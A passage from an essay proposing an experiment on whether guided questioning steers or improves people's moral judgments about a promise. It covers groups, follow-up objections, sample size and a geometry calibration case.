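The difference between the first two groups would show how much the answer depends on the questioner's target. Some people would start near one end of the scale and be questioned further towards that end, so regression to the mean could not explain any movement in that direction. The third group would show what happens when people just think about the case for longer, and the fourth would show whether questions achieve anything that a clear explanation does not.

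Afterwards, each participant would explain her view and judge some new cases, such as Ruth's promise to water Tom's garden until he came home from hospital, or her promise to find a home for his dog after his death. A participant who thinks the diary promise binds because Tom relied on Ruth to act after he died should say the same about the dog but not about the garden. The markers should not know which conversation she had, and they should judge whether her answers fit her own reason, even if they disagree with that reason.

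A month after the first conversation, a second questioner who knows nothing about it would present half of each group with the strongest objection to each participant's current view. The other half would have an unrelated conversation, to show how much views change without the objection. The researchers would ask participants who change their minds which premise they now reject, since someone who had only gone along with both questioners would probably have little to say.

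The experiment would need roughly 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.3, about the size that Li and colleagues found. About a fifth of the participants in Lyu's first experiment did not complete all three rounds, so researchers should start with about 1,100 people, or more if they want to compare the two halves of each group at the end. They should use several moral cases and more than one script for each side, since one badly written argument could decide the result. Because the effects of steering may last for weeks, they should finish by explaining the experiment to participants and showing them both arguments.

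Even then, the researchers could not tell which group was right about the promise. They could check how well their tests detect truth by running the same experiment on the double square, with one questioner leading people to the correct answer, the diagonal, and another leading them to a wrong one, a side of three feet. If the people led to the diagonal gave better explanations, solved more new problems and kept their answer when the second questioner challenged it, the tests would have picked out the true answer. A similar pattern for one view of Ruth's promise would be some evidence for that view, though weaker, because nobody can check it by counting squares, as they can with the diagonal.
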